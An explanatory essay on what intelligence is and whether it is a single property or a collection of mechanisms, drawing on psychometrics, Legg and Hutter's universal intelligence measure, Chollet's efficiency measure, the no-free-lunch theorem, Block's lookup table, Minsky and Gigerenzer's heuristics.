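# Intelligence as effective behaviour in varied and new situations, and whether it is one property or many

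## The definition and the question it leaves open

Intelligence is a property that people attribute to one another, to animals and to machines, usually based on how well they solve problems. Researchers have never agreed on what it is. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, cite a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen definitions, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many of the seventy nevertheless come close to a single idea, which gives a working definition: intelligence is the ability to behave effectively across many situations, including new ones.

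A being could meet that definition by having a great deal of one quality, or by having many unrelated mechanisms that together cover most of what it encounters. Psychologists have argued over these possibilities since Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence in 1904, and AI researchers have since taken up the argument.

### Where the definition comes from

Rudolf Pintner, an early psychologist of mental testing, defined intelligence as the "ability to adapt oneself adequately to relatively new situations in life". This covers most of the working definition. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who devised a test in the early 1900s to find children who needed special schooling, wrote of judgement and adapting to circumstances. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems. James Drever included learning to meet a new situation as well as meeting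 it at once, and David Wechsler, whose tests clinicians still use in revised form, included dealing effectively with the environment.

Definitions of intelligence in AI refer to goals in place of "life". James Albus described intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, where an appropriate action is one that raises the chance of success. The definitions Legg and Hutter collected commonly treat intelligence as a property of an individual agent interacting with its environment, related to its success at some goal and dependent on how well it adapts to different goals and environments. They condensed this to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and have also expressed this definition mathematically.

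Some definitions in the collection include an answer to whether intelligence is one property or many. Binet called judgement a "fundamental faculty". Cyril Burt described a general capacity that enters into everything a child says, does or thinks, whereas Anne Anastasi held that intelligence is a composite of several functions rather than a single ability. Either kind of definition settles the question by stipulation, which is a good reason to prefer one that leaves it open.

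### Effective, varied and new

Behaviour is effective only relative to a goal, so someone has to decide whose goal counts. The psychologist Robert Sternberg uses the person's own goal, such as getting good grades or becoming a very good basketball player, and treats intelligence as skill in achieving it. For living things, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) uses survival and reproduction as the standard. A chess program has no desires, and programmers gave it the goal of winning. The working definition allows any of these goals, provided the observer sets the goal before judging the behaviour.

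The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, doubt that human observers can judge intelligence without applying human standards. People think California ground squirrels are clever for chewing up discarded rattlesnake skin and rubbing it on their bodies, which disguises their scent. Nobody finds it clever when a squirrel freezes in front of a car, although freezing is a sound response to predators that detect movement. These examples are a fair warning against quick verdicts, but we can tell the two cases apart without a human standard, by whether the behaviour helps the squirrel stay alive. Freezing works against the predators that shaped the habit but fails against cars.

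A billion dollars can also make a person more effective, but few people would call it intelligence. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, suggests reserving the word for whatever helps an agent both choose or develop plans that suit its values and carry them out. Wealth and charisma mainly help an agent carry out plans. The distinction is not sharp, since money can also buy knowledge and advice.

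The definition gives no number for "many situations", and it is hard to see what number would be right, because the count depends on how finely one divides situations. A chess program faces an enormous number of positions, but they all belong to one game. For AI systems, *On the universal definition of intelligence* proposes checking whether the scope of a learned task widens. By this test, a system trained to recognise faces in Japan has adapted if it then recognises faces in Kenya and the Netherlands, even though it still recognises only faces.

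Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that an agent's performance generally does not carry over to a new context, and that the context of human performance includes language, technology and other people. They conclude that intelligence belongs to the agent together with its context, and that there is no common scale for comparing agents. Someone who accepts that performance depends on context can still compare two agents over a stated range of situations with stated aids. The result applies to that range, and it may be impossible to rank two agents that do well in different ranges.

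Gignac and Szodorai require the test to be new to the person taking it, who ideally should not even know what type of question is coming, because a score reached through long practice measures expertise. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them, but two college students reached 68 and 82 after some 250 hours of training.

It is not enough for a situation to be new to the individual. A bird on its first migration has never flown the route, but natural selection has already equipped it for the journey. *On the universal definition of intelligence* counts migration as intelligent behaviour, while Gignac and Szodorai exclude it because it is partly instinct. The working definition also excludes it, because it counts a situation as new only if neither the agent nor whatever shaped the agent (evolution, a teacher, a designer) prepared for it specifically. More general preparation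 is allowed, since nothing can cope with a situation for which it has no preparation at all. Pintner makes the same allowance with the word "relatively".

### An ability and what produces it

On the working definition, a person making dinner in a strange kitchen is more intelligent than a chess program, and a chess program is more intelligent than a thermostat. The thermostat is effective at one thing, under conditions its designer foresaw. The chess program can handle some novelty, since it plays well from positions that have never occurred before, but only within chess. The cook has to find the pans, work out an unfamiliar stove, replace a missing ingredient and deal with the fire if the oil ignites. We can rank the three this way without looking inside any of them.

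Calling something intelligent in this sense is like saying that it can swim. Trout, dogs and many people can swim. Knowing this about an animal lets us predict what will happen if it falls into a river, but not whether it will use fins, legs or arms. Barack and Jaegle explain this in terms of dispositions. A disposition is a standing potential that shows itself under the right conditions, as a fragile glass breaks when struck. A student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has never seen, and a talented tennis player could play matches that never take place.

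Barack and Jaegle also argue that intelligence cannot itself be a mechanism. A mechanism's parts, their activities and their causal organisation make it the mechanism it is. Two people with very different brains may be equally intelligent, and an animal or an artificial network may match a human at a particular task. If intelligence were the mechanism, each of these would have a different intelligence. An opponent can reply that the mechanisms might share a more abstract structure. Barack and Jaegle find it implausible that one structure would fit so much variety, but this is a judgement about likelihood and does not rule out that intelligence is a single quality.

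A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb when properly connected, but no one or two of these parts can do so alone. Barack and Jaegle use this example to argue that an ability can belong jointly to an agent and its surroundings. The example also applies within an agent, which may have a real and reliable ability that none of its components has.

Gignac and Szodorai criticise Legg and Hutter's definition for not specifying the mechanisms behind intelligent behaviour. Their own definition requires perceptual and cognitive processes in humans and computational algorithms in machines, which may help distinguish human from machine intelligence. But Legg and Hutter's omission is an advantage for an inquiry into what produces the ability.

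### Terms from the study of test scores

Much of the evidence on whether intelligence is one property or many comes from mental tests and uses a few statistical terms. A correlation is a number that shows how closely two measurements go together across a group. It is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when there is no such tendency, and negative when high values of one go with low values of the other. Scott Alexander's blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) gives 0.72 as the correlation between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The correlation between grip strength in the two hands is 0.76. Even with a correlation of 0.72, some brilliant writers can be unable to do mathematics.

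The positive manifold is the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across people. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on spatial puzzles and on remembering strings of numbers. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation at roughly 0.45 to 0.50.

The general factor, or g, is the one statistical dimension that best summarises these correlations. Researchers extract it with factor analysis, which replaces many scores with a few, and each person has a position on the dimension. The general factor accounts for about 40 per cent of all differences in scores, a fraction called its share of variance, according to Serpico's encyclopedia entry *Intelligence* (2025). The remaining differences reflect groups of related skills such as verbal or spatial ability, factors specific to single tests, and errors of measurement.

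The 40 per cent figure describes variation across a population. It does not mean that two fifths of a person's test performance comes from a general ability. Serpico makes the related point that g is "more general" than verbal or spatial ability only in the sense that it accounts for more of the variance. This does not show whether g causes those other abilities.

### Three claims that one word can carry

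Someone who speaks of intelligence may be claiming only that it is a useful summary word. They may also mean that individuals differ mostly along one dimension. Or they may mean that a single essential quality produces effective behaviour in every domain, and that the amount of it determines how intelligent something is.

Hardly anyone disputes that the word "intelligence" is useful. In the textbook *Human Intelligence*, Sternberg observes that as long as people differ in their skill at solving real problems, they will invent a concept like it, whatever they call it. He adds that nobody can say for certain that any one thing in the brain constitutes intelligence.

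Whether differences fall mostly along one dimension depends on the facts, and partly on how large a share counts as "mostly". Spearman thought general intelligence predominates among several facets. Louis Thurstone proposed seven abilities of roughly equal importance, and many later theorists have put a general factor above narrower abilities in a hierarchy. A dimension that accounts for 40 per cent of the variance is large, but more than half of the variance lies outside it.

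A single dimension of differences and a single cause of the ability are easy to run together. *General intelligence*, another GreaterWrong page, separates them with an example from flight. Someone trying to build the first flying machine ought to ask how birds stay up at all. It would be little use to measure many pigeons for speed and turning radius and work out each one's "Fly-Q". All healthy pigeons have wings, so having wings explains none of the differences between them, and without wings none of them would fly. (The page is no attack on general ability. Its concern is with whatever separates humans from chimpanzees.)

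Conversely, people's abilities could vary along one dimension even if each ability had its own mechanism, because the same influences could affect many of them. Astral Codex Ten lists schooling, childhood nutrition, exposure to lead and skill at taking tests among the reasons why people who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others.

Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, accepted part of this. As Gignac and Szodorai report, he thought it was a mistake to regard g as a psychological process, since it appears only in comparisons between people. He also thought it "inescapable" that some general feature of neural function lies behind the correlations, perhaps the number of neurons or how fast they conduct signals. Such a feature would be a real property of each individual and a common cause of the correlations. That would not be enough to make it a single essential quality,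 because fast nerves might improve every mental process without being what makes any of them possible.

Some evidence comes from variation within individuals. Florian Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 people nine tests of memory and processing speed on 100 occasions over six months. To some extent, someone's good days on one test were also good days on the others, especially across the two kinds of memory in the study. The link was weaker than when different people were compared. Gignac and Szodorai take this as support for a common cognitive foundation, but differences in sleep from night to night could produce the same pattern.

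People who argue against a single essential quality deny that one property causes the ability to act effectively in varied and new situations. They can still use the word "intelligence" and leave it to measurement to determine how far differences between people follow one dimension.

### Useful concepts without essences

Many ordinary words are useful even though no single property corresponds to them. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game". Chess, football and patience overlap in various ways, as members of a family do in build or features, but there need be no trait that all games share. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) names this idea of family resemblance among the philosophical sources of psychologists' theories of concepts. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues, whose work Epstein (1982) reviews in *Mythological Character of Categorization Research in Psychology*,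 examined many natural categories whose members have no easily specified set of features in common.

A related idea is the cluster concept, which picks out properties that tend to occur together, none of which is indispensable. Alexander's example in the Astral Codex Ten essay is strength. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is a short way of saying that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and many other things. If Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger are compared, and one is the better boxer while the other lifts more, there may be no answer to which is stronger. The concept would become worthless if arm strength did not correlate with grip strength and neither correlated with winning fights.

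By that standard, the positive manifold supports using the word "intelligence", but it creates a difficulty for Desmond and Haslam, who describe intelligence as a label on a bag of independent traits. If the traits were statistically independent, having one would be no guide to having another, and the label would not be useful. Their argument is better read as a claim about origins. On this reading, the traits arose at different times in human evolution and now occur together in humans, and the label, like "rainbow", picks out something real from a human point of view.

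The philosopher Richard Boyd's homeostatic property cluster is a stricter version of the cluster idea, in which underlying mechanisms keep the properties together. In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, Serpico (2018) considers applying it to intelligence, in place of the essentialism he finds in psychometrics and behavioural genetics. He has reservations about the cluster theory too, and suggests that we need not treat intelligence as a natural kind in any sense.

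Some concepts, such as mass, refer to a single quantity that everything has in some amount. Togelius (2023) discusses a parody paper on the impossibility of "supersized" machines, which mocks arguments against superintelligent machines by applying them to very large ones. He finds the jokes clever but notes that they rely on intelligence being the same sort of thing as mass. He thinks that is unlikely, because mass has a simple quantitative definition and, in his view, nobody has found one for intelligence, though several people have tried.

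## Formal definitions and what their scores mean

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns its one-sentence definition of intelligence into an equation that gives any agent a single score. How the equation combines the agent's results determines whether we can read that score as the amount of some quality the agent has.

### A score over every computable environment

In the equation, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends observations and rewards between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the coins, and wins a dollar if it guessed right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are biased, it may do better by keeping count of the results and changing its guess. Almost any game, test or practical problem can take this form,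 with the goal built into the rule for giving rewards.

The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) stands for the agent's "universal intelligence". The agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far. The rule describes only behaviour, so π could be a program or a person pressing keys. The environment μ is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

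K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string usually has high complexity because no short program prints it. The length depends somewhat on which computer runs the program, so the definition fixes one general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

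E is infinite, so Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight. They gave simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer because the rule behind it is simpler. Agents that prefer simpler rules in this way score higher under Legg and Hutter's weighting.

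The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not on how hard it is to do well there. A simple environment can be hard, and a very intricate one might give full reward whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A very basic learner would beat it. This learner records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed in a table, and picks the action with the best record nine times out of ten. Legg and Hutter then improve the learner in steps. If it remembers the last two rounds, it can also learn to alternate between two actions when alternating is rewarded. If it adds up the next two rewards it expects, it will climb a playground slide to get the reward for sliding down, while a short-sighted agent would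 usually stay at the bottom and collect a small reward for resting.

They did not know where a human would rank on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score as well or better.

### Equal scores from different abilities

Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest descriptions are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, while agent B does moderately well in the simplest and better in the others.

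| | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second environment | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third environment | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with the weights reversed | | 0.125 | 0.65 |

A gets its whole score from the first environment. B gets 0.2 from the first, 0.2 from the second and 0.1 from the third. If we reverse the weights, so that the third environment counts for 1/2 and the first for 1/8, B scores about five times as much as A, although neither agent has changed.

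The equal scores of 0.5 give us no reason to think that A and B have anything in common. A may have one trick that happens to suit the first environment. B may have a general method or three unrelated tricks, and would score the same either way. We can always add up results to get one number, so a single score is no evidence that a single property produced the results.

The improved learners show this too. An agent's score goes up when it gets a longer memory, and again when it looks further ahead. Memory and planning are different mechanisms, and an agent could have either without the other. This is consistent with Legg and Hutter, who deliberately put no limits on how an agent works inside.

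Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, treats simpler ones as more likely, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Someone who believes intelligence is one property could point to AIXI because it is a single procedure that works in an enormous range of environments. Perhaps people and machines are intelligent to the extent that they approximate it.

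That is a coherent hypothesis, but the equation does not support it over the alternatives. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. An agent can also do well in a particular world by starting with knowledge of it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one controlled by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads, even though AIXI would do better than a specialised driving system at problems unrelated to driving.

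### The choice of reference machine

Replacing the reference machine changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, because the new machine can run a fixed-length program that imitates the old one. Legg and Hutter expected the difference to be small for reasonable machines. But K appears in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

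*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly the choice of reference machine can affect AIXI's behaviour. For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives a very large weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the rule, and gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. A version of AIXI that uses this machine will keep to the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never discovers that the penalty isn't real, because it would have to break the rule to find out.

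An AIXI that relies on one machine can score as close as we like to the minimum on a measure that relies on another. We can also leave AIXI alone and change the measure, putting nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, and an agent that makes a different first move scores almost 1. For any rule that a program can follow, including doing nothing, some choice of machine gives that rule very nearly the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

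Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. They report that Markus Müller tried to derive an answer from how easily machines can simulate one another, and found that the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. We could require a machine that is easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. The contrived machines may also not be far from ordinary ones. If AIXI breaks the rule only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, then by Leike and Hutter's bound the contrived machine needs only about ten extra bits to simulate an ordinary one.

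The same freedom does much less harm in pure prediction. Someone who predicts a sequence sees the right answer each time, whatever they predicted, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. An agent, by contrast, sees only the results of the actions it took.

### Efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring performance alone, arguing that developers can raise a system's skill by building in what they know about the task or by supplying more training data. For example, a program might store a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good response to each, and deal with a new situation by looking up the most similar one. If its developers can generate unlimited data, they can make it as good at the game as they like, but it will still fail in any situation unlike those it has stored.

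His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. We assume that a strong human chess player is intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have used some more general ability to learn it. We cannot assume this about a machine that became good at chess in another way.

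Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a stated range of tasks. Roughly speaking, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He multiplies this by a weight for how much the task matters and averages the results over all the tasks in the range. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. He divides both by the length of the shortest program that solves the task, so priors equal 1 if the system already contains that whole program. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

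Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for each. One needs 0.2 of experience and the other needs 1.1. A slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because information it failed to absorb counts again when it reappears. The contributions are 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5, so the first system is four times as intelligent on this task, although both end up equally skilled.

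Legg and Hutter's measure gives the most weight to environments with simple rules. In Chollet's measure, a task has no generalisation difficulty if the simplest rule that fits the training also works afterwards, so a puzzle like 2, 4, 6, 8 would contribute nothing to the score. To show how a simple rule can fail, Chollet imagines a system that has to label numbers as true or false. In training it learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and one of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". If −0.1 then turns out to be true, that rule fails, but a longer program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

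Chollet also distinguishes systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by going through every possible game does not generalise at all, because it faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind, as when an image classifier sorts new pictures of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the designers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would show broad generalisation. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he said humans, and possibly some other species, were the only examples of systems that could do this.

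He insists that a test should be new to the developer as well as to the system, which is close to what the working definition requires of a new situation. He also notes that people today cope with situations that never arose during human evolution.

Chollet matches his levels to the hierarchy that psychologists find in test scores, with extreme generalisation corresponding to the general factor at the top. The parallel is loose because his levels describe how new a task can be for a single system, while the general factor describes how people differ from one another.

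Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's does not require intelligence to be a single quality. It is an average over tasks, so a system that learns languages quickly and finds its way around slowly could get the same score as one that does the reverse. Chollet thinks people learn efficiently because they are born with assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and space. He thinks they also have more general assumptions that guide learning itself, such as that events have causes and that space and time are continuous. He rejects both the view that the human mind is only a bundle of special-purpose programs and the view that it is a blank slate. His account leaves room for a general ability to learn, with a good deal of specialised help.

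Efficiency is also narrower than the working definition. A person who handles new situations well after a long education is intelligent by that definition, even if she was slow to learn. Chollet accepts that other definitions may be valid for other purposes and offers his as a guide for AI research.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem, which people often use to argue against the idea of general intelligence. It concerns optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem. As Chollet explains it, any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse than average on others.

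A small prediction problem shows the same effect. Suppose a sequence has three digits, each 0 or 1, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. We see the first two digits and have to guess the third. Guessing that the second digit will repeat is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the opposite guess is right for the other four. Both methods succeed half the time, and no method can do better, because each pair of opening digits is followed equally often by 0 and by 1.

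Suppose instead that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sequences have 1/12 each. The first method is now right two thirds of the time and the second only one third, because the first happens to fit a regularity in this world.

The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply to their measure, which gives more weight to simple environments. They allow that a more general theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but they knew of none in 2007. Chollet observes that the problems that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over all mathematically possible problems, because the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment.

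He takes the theorem as a reason to expect human intelligence, like physical fitness, to be broad but not universal. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a map, and the time they take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. When the task is to find the longest route, they do worse than they would by always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are similar in form, but only the first resembles navigation. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, but they are much worse at it in three and effectively unable to do it in four. Yet they can play the piano and solve problems in linear algebra, which evolution did not prepare them for.

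Leike and Hutter have a related result that does not depend on averages. For any agent and any rival, they can construct an environment that rewards the agent and punishes the rival. So no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one.

So no quality can make an agent more effective than its rivals in every possible domain. But a defender of general intelligence doesn't need so strong a claim. One way of learning that worked wherever the world had certain regularities, such as simple causes, would be enough if our world has those regularities nearly everywhere. A large set of tricks might also exploit them. The theorem implies that a successful agent's assumptions must suit its world, whether it has one assumption or hundreds.

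### The giant lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block published an objection to definitions that consider only behaviour. He described a machine that looks up every reply in a gigantic table and so passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Its answers would be as good as a person's, but it does not seem to have any intelligence. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the objection applies to their measure as much as to the Turing test.

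Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent, including AIXI, a program that follows a lookup table can score almost as well. The table records what the agent would do in every possible history up to some number of steps, and after that the program repeats one action forever. Their version of the measure gives less and less weight to later rewards, so we can make the gap in scores as small as we like by making the table long enough.

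Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care, because a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the ability they set out to define, however inefficient it is. They add that the table would be unfeasibly large. With ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^100 sequences of a hundred observations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, anything that behaves this well is doing something other than looking up answers. So we need not worry about mistaking such a table for an intelligent machine, but this does not answer Block's question, which was whether the table would be intelligent if it existed.

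The working definition gives a better answer, because it requires new situations. Each line of the table prepares the machine for one situation. Whoever filled it in had to work out beforehand what to do in every case, so the machine meets nothing new until the table runs out, and after that it only repeats itself. By the working definition the machine is not intelligent, though the table's author may well be. It also scores zero on Chollet's measure, because it starts with the whole solution and so has no generalisation difficulty to overcome. Both answers depend on where an agent's behaviour came from, so watching it perform is not enough to judge its intelligence.

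Block's machine is also an extreme case of intelligence as a collection of tricks, with a separate mechanism for every situation. Anyone who thinks intelligence is such a collection has to show that the tricks work in situations nobody prepared them for, because otherwise the collection is only a smaller version of Block's table.

### Whether any weighting is the right one

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single scale of general intelligence must be arbitrary. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments, and say that it is more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no definitive way to divide them into types or decide how much each type should count. If one model gives a system an intelligence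 of 3.56, there will always be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the usual weights favour humans. People can achieve their goals in only a tiny part of the universe, and would fail almost at once in the deep sea or interstellar space. They cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that calling a self-driving car unintelligent because it fails in a chess tournament may be as unfair as a dolphin faulting us for our poor skills in the sea. They expect AI systems to be "strange" intelligences, which combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make.

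Leike and Hutter's results count heavily against the reply that Occam's razor supplies a principled weighting, because "simple" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a reference machine. Chollet accepts that the choice of weighting is subjective. He builds the value of each task into his formula, argues that human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present, and rejects the attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale. His approach is enough for many practical purposes, but it concedes most of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim.

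Their argument may leave us unable to put every agent in order, but we can still rank many pairs of them without choosing weights arbitrarily. In the example with three environments, agent A beats B only if the first environment carries more than four sevenths of the total weight. Someone who doesn't know the right weights, but is sure that no environment deserves more than half, can say that B is ahead. An agent C that earned 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 would beat B whatever the weights were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for such comparisons when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard.

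Correlations between abilities also reduce the problem. If agents that do well in one environment usually do well in the others, most choices of weights will produce much the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Their argument could therefore be weak for people who take the same tests and strong for a comparison between a person, a dolphin and a chess program.

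Even if a score is arbitrary, there could still be a single underlying quality. No way of combining a car's results in different races is uniquely correct, yet the power of its engine is a single quantity that affects all of them. If some quality in people or machines produced effective behaviour in every domain, we could rank them by how much of it they had, without choosing weights for the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recognise that a measurable capacity of this kind would partly solve the problem, but they doubt that there is one because they see no reason why skill at seeing objects in a cluttered scene should belong together with skill at verbal puzzles. But abilities that seem unrelated can have a common cause, and we can at least measure whether people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

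## Whether a collection of tricks can cope with new situations

Block's lookup table fails in any situation its author did not foresee. People often manage in such situations. They find their way around strange cities, learn to use machines that did not exist when they were at school, and mend things with whatever is available. Anyone who thinks intelligence is a collection of tricks has to explain how such a collection can cope with the unforeseen.

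### Many mechanisms and no central one

Marvin Minsky, one of the pioneers of AI, gave the idea its best-known form in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In the section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he asks what magical trick makes us intelligent and answers that "there is no trick". He attributes the power of human intelligence to a great variety of methods rather than one perfect principle. Everyday competence impressed him as much as symphonies did, and his examples include the fact that most people go through life without putting a fork in their eye or leaving a room by the window.

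Minsky calls the parts of a mind "agents", and each does something so simple that it needs no intelligence. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks, which the agents can do together but not alone. An agent called Builder switches on other agents that start the tower, add blocks and stop when the tower is high enough. The agent for adding a block relies in turn on agents that find a block, get it and put it on top.

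Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert began working on this theory in the early 1970s. According to the Academy of Achievement's profile of Minsky, they thought a mind needs such diversity because different tasks require fundamentally different mechanisms. *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) opens with the related claim that thousands of specialised subsystems do the brain's work, so psychologists should not copy physicists in looking for the simplest unifying theory.

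In a recorded interview, Minsky compared the mind to what people call the survival instinct. He said that no such instinct exists, only a collection of mechanisms that help with problems in different situations. An animal that gets hungry, blinks when something comes near its eye and backs away from cliffs will behave as if it had a general wish to stay alive. But all three mechanisms deal with dangers that its ancestors faced repeatedly. Squirrels have such mechanisms too, but these do not protect the squirrel that freezes in front of a car.

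Evolution gives some reason to expect many mechanisms, because natural selection can only change existing animals bit by bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, explained why in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). If a mechanism needs ten genes and half the population has each one, only about one individual in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) will have all ten. Selection can therefore rarely favour the complete mechanism, so complex mechanisms have to evolve in steps.

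This explains how mechanisms arise but not how widely each one applies. A general ability to learn could also have evolved in steps, as eyes did. Yudkowsky himself thinks something fairly general separates humans from other animals.

### A rule that ignores most of the evidence

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, which are simple rules that give good enough answers from little information. Each heuristic suits environments with a certain structure. Its three parts determine where to look for information, when to stop looking, and how to decide.

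The heuristic they call take-the-best chooses which of two things has more of something, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, which are yes-or-no facts about each city. The validity of a cue is how often it gives the right answer when it gives one at all. If exactly one city in a pair has a team in the top football league, and that city is the larger one in 87 out of 100 such pairs, the cue has a validity of 0.87. The procedure is as follows:

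1. Put the cues in order of validity, with the highest first.
2. Check the first cue for both cities.
3. If only one city has it, choose that city and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if there are none left.

Suppose the first three cues are whether a city is the national capital, whether it hosts trade exhibitions and whether it has a top football team. Neither city is the capital and both host exhibitions, so the first two cues don't distinguish them. Only one has a top team, so take-the-best chooses that city without using the remaining cues, even if they all favour the other city.

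Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight, chosen to fit the known cases as closely as possible, and adds up the results. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two methods on 20 data sets, with subjects that included school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. They fitted each method to half the cases in a set, then tested how well it judged pairs from the other half.

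| | Take-the-best | Multiple regression |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the cases it learned from | 75% | 77% |
| Correct on new cases | 71% | 68% |
| Average number of cues used | 2.4 | 7.7 |

Guessing would be right half the time. On the new cases, take-the-best was right only three percentage points more often than regression, but it used less than a third as much information.

With yes-or-no cues, take-the-best always gives the same answer as a weighted sum in which each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1. So it cannot find any pattern that a weighted sum would miss. Regression can choose other weights, but with few cases to learn from, it will fit some of them to chance patterns in the data. Collins explains in *Model complexity* that a simple model may be biased, meaning consistently wrong in the same way, and still predict well because random variation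 in the data affects it less. With plenty of data, regression should no longer have this problem. Take-the-best will do badly wherever several weak cues together are a better guide than one strong cue.

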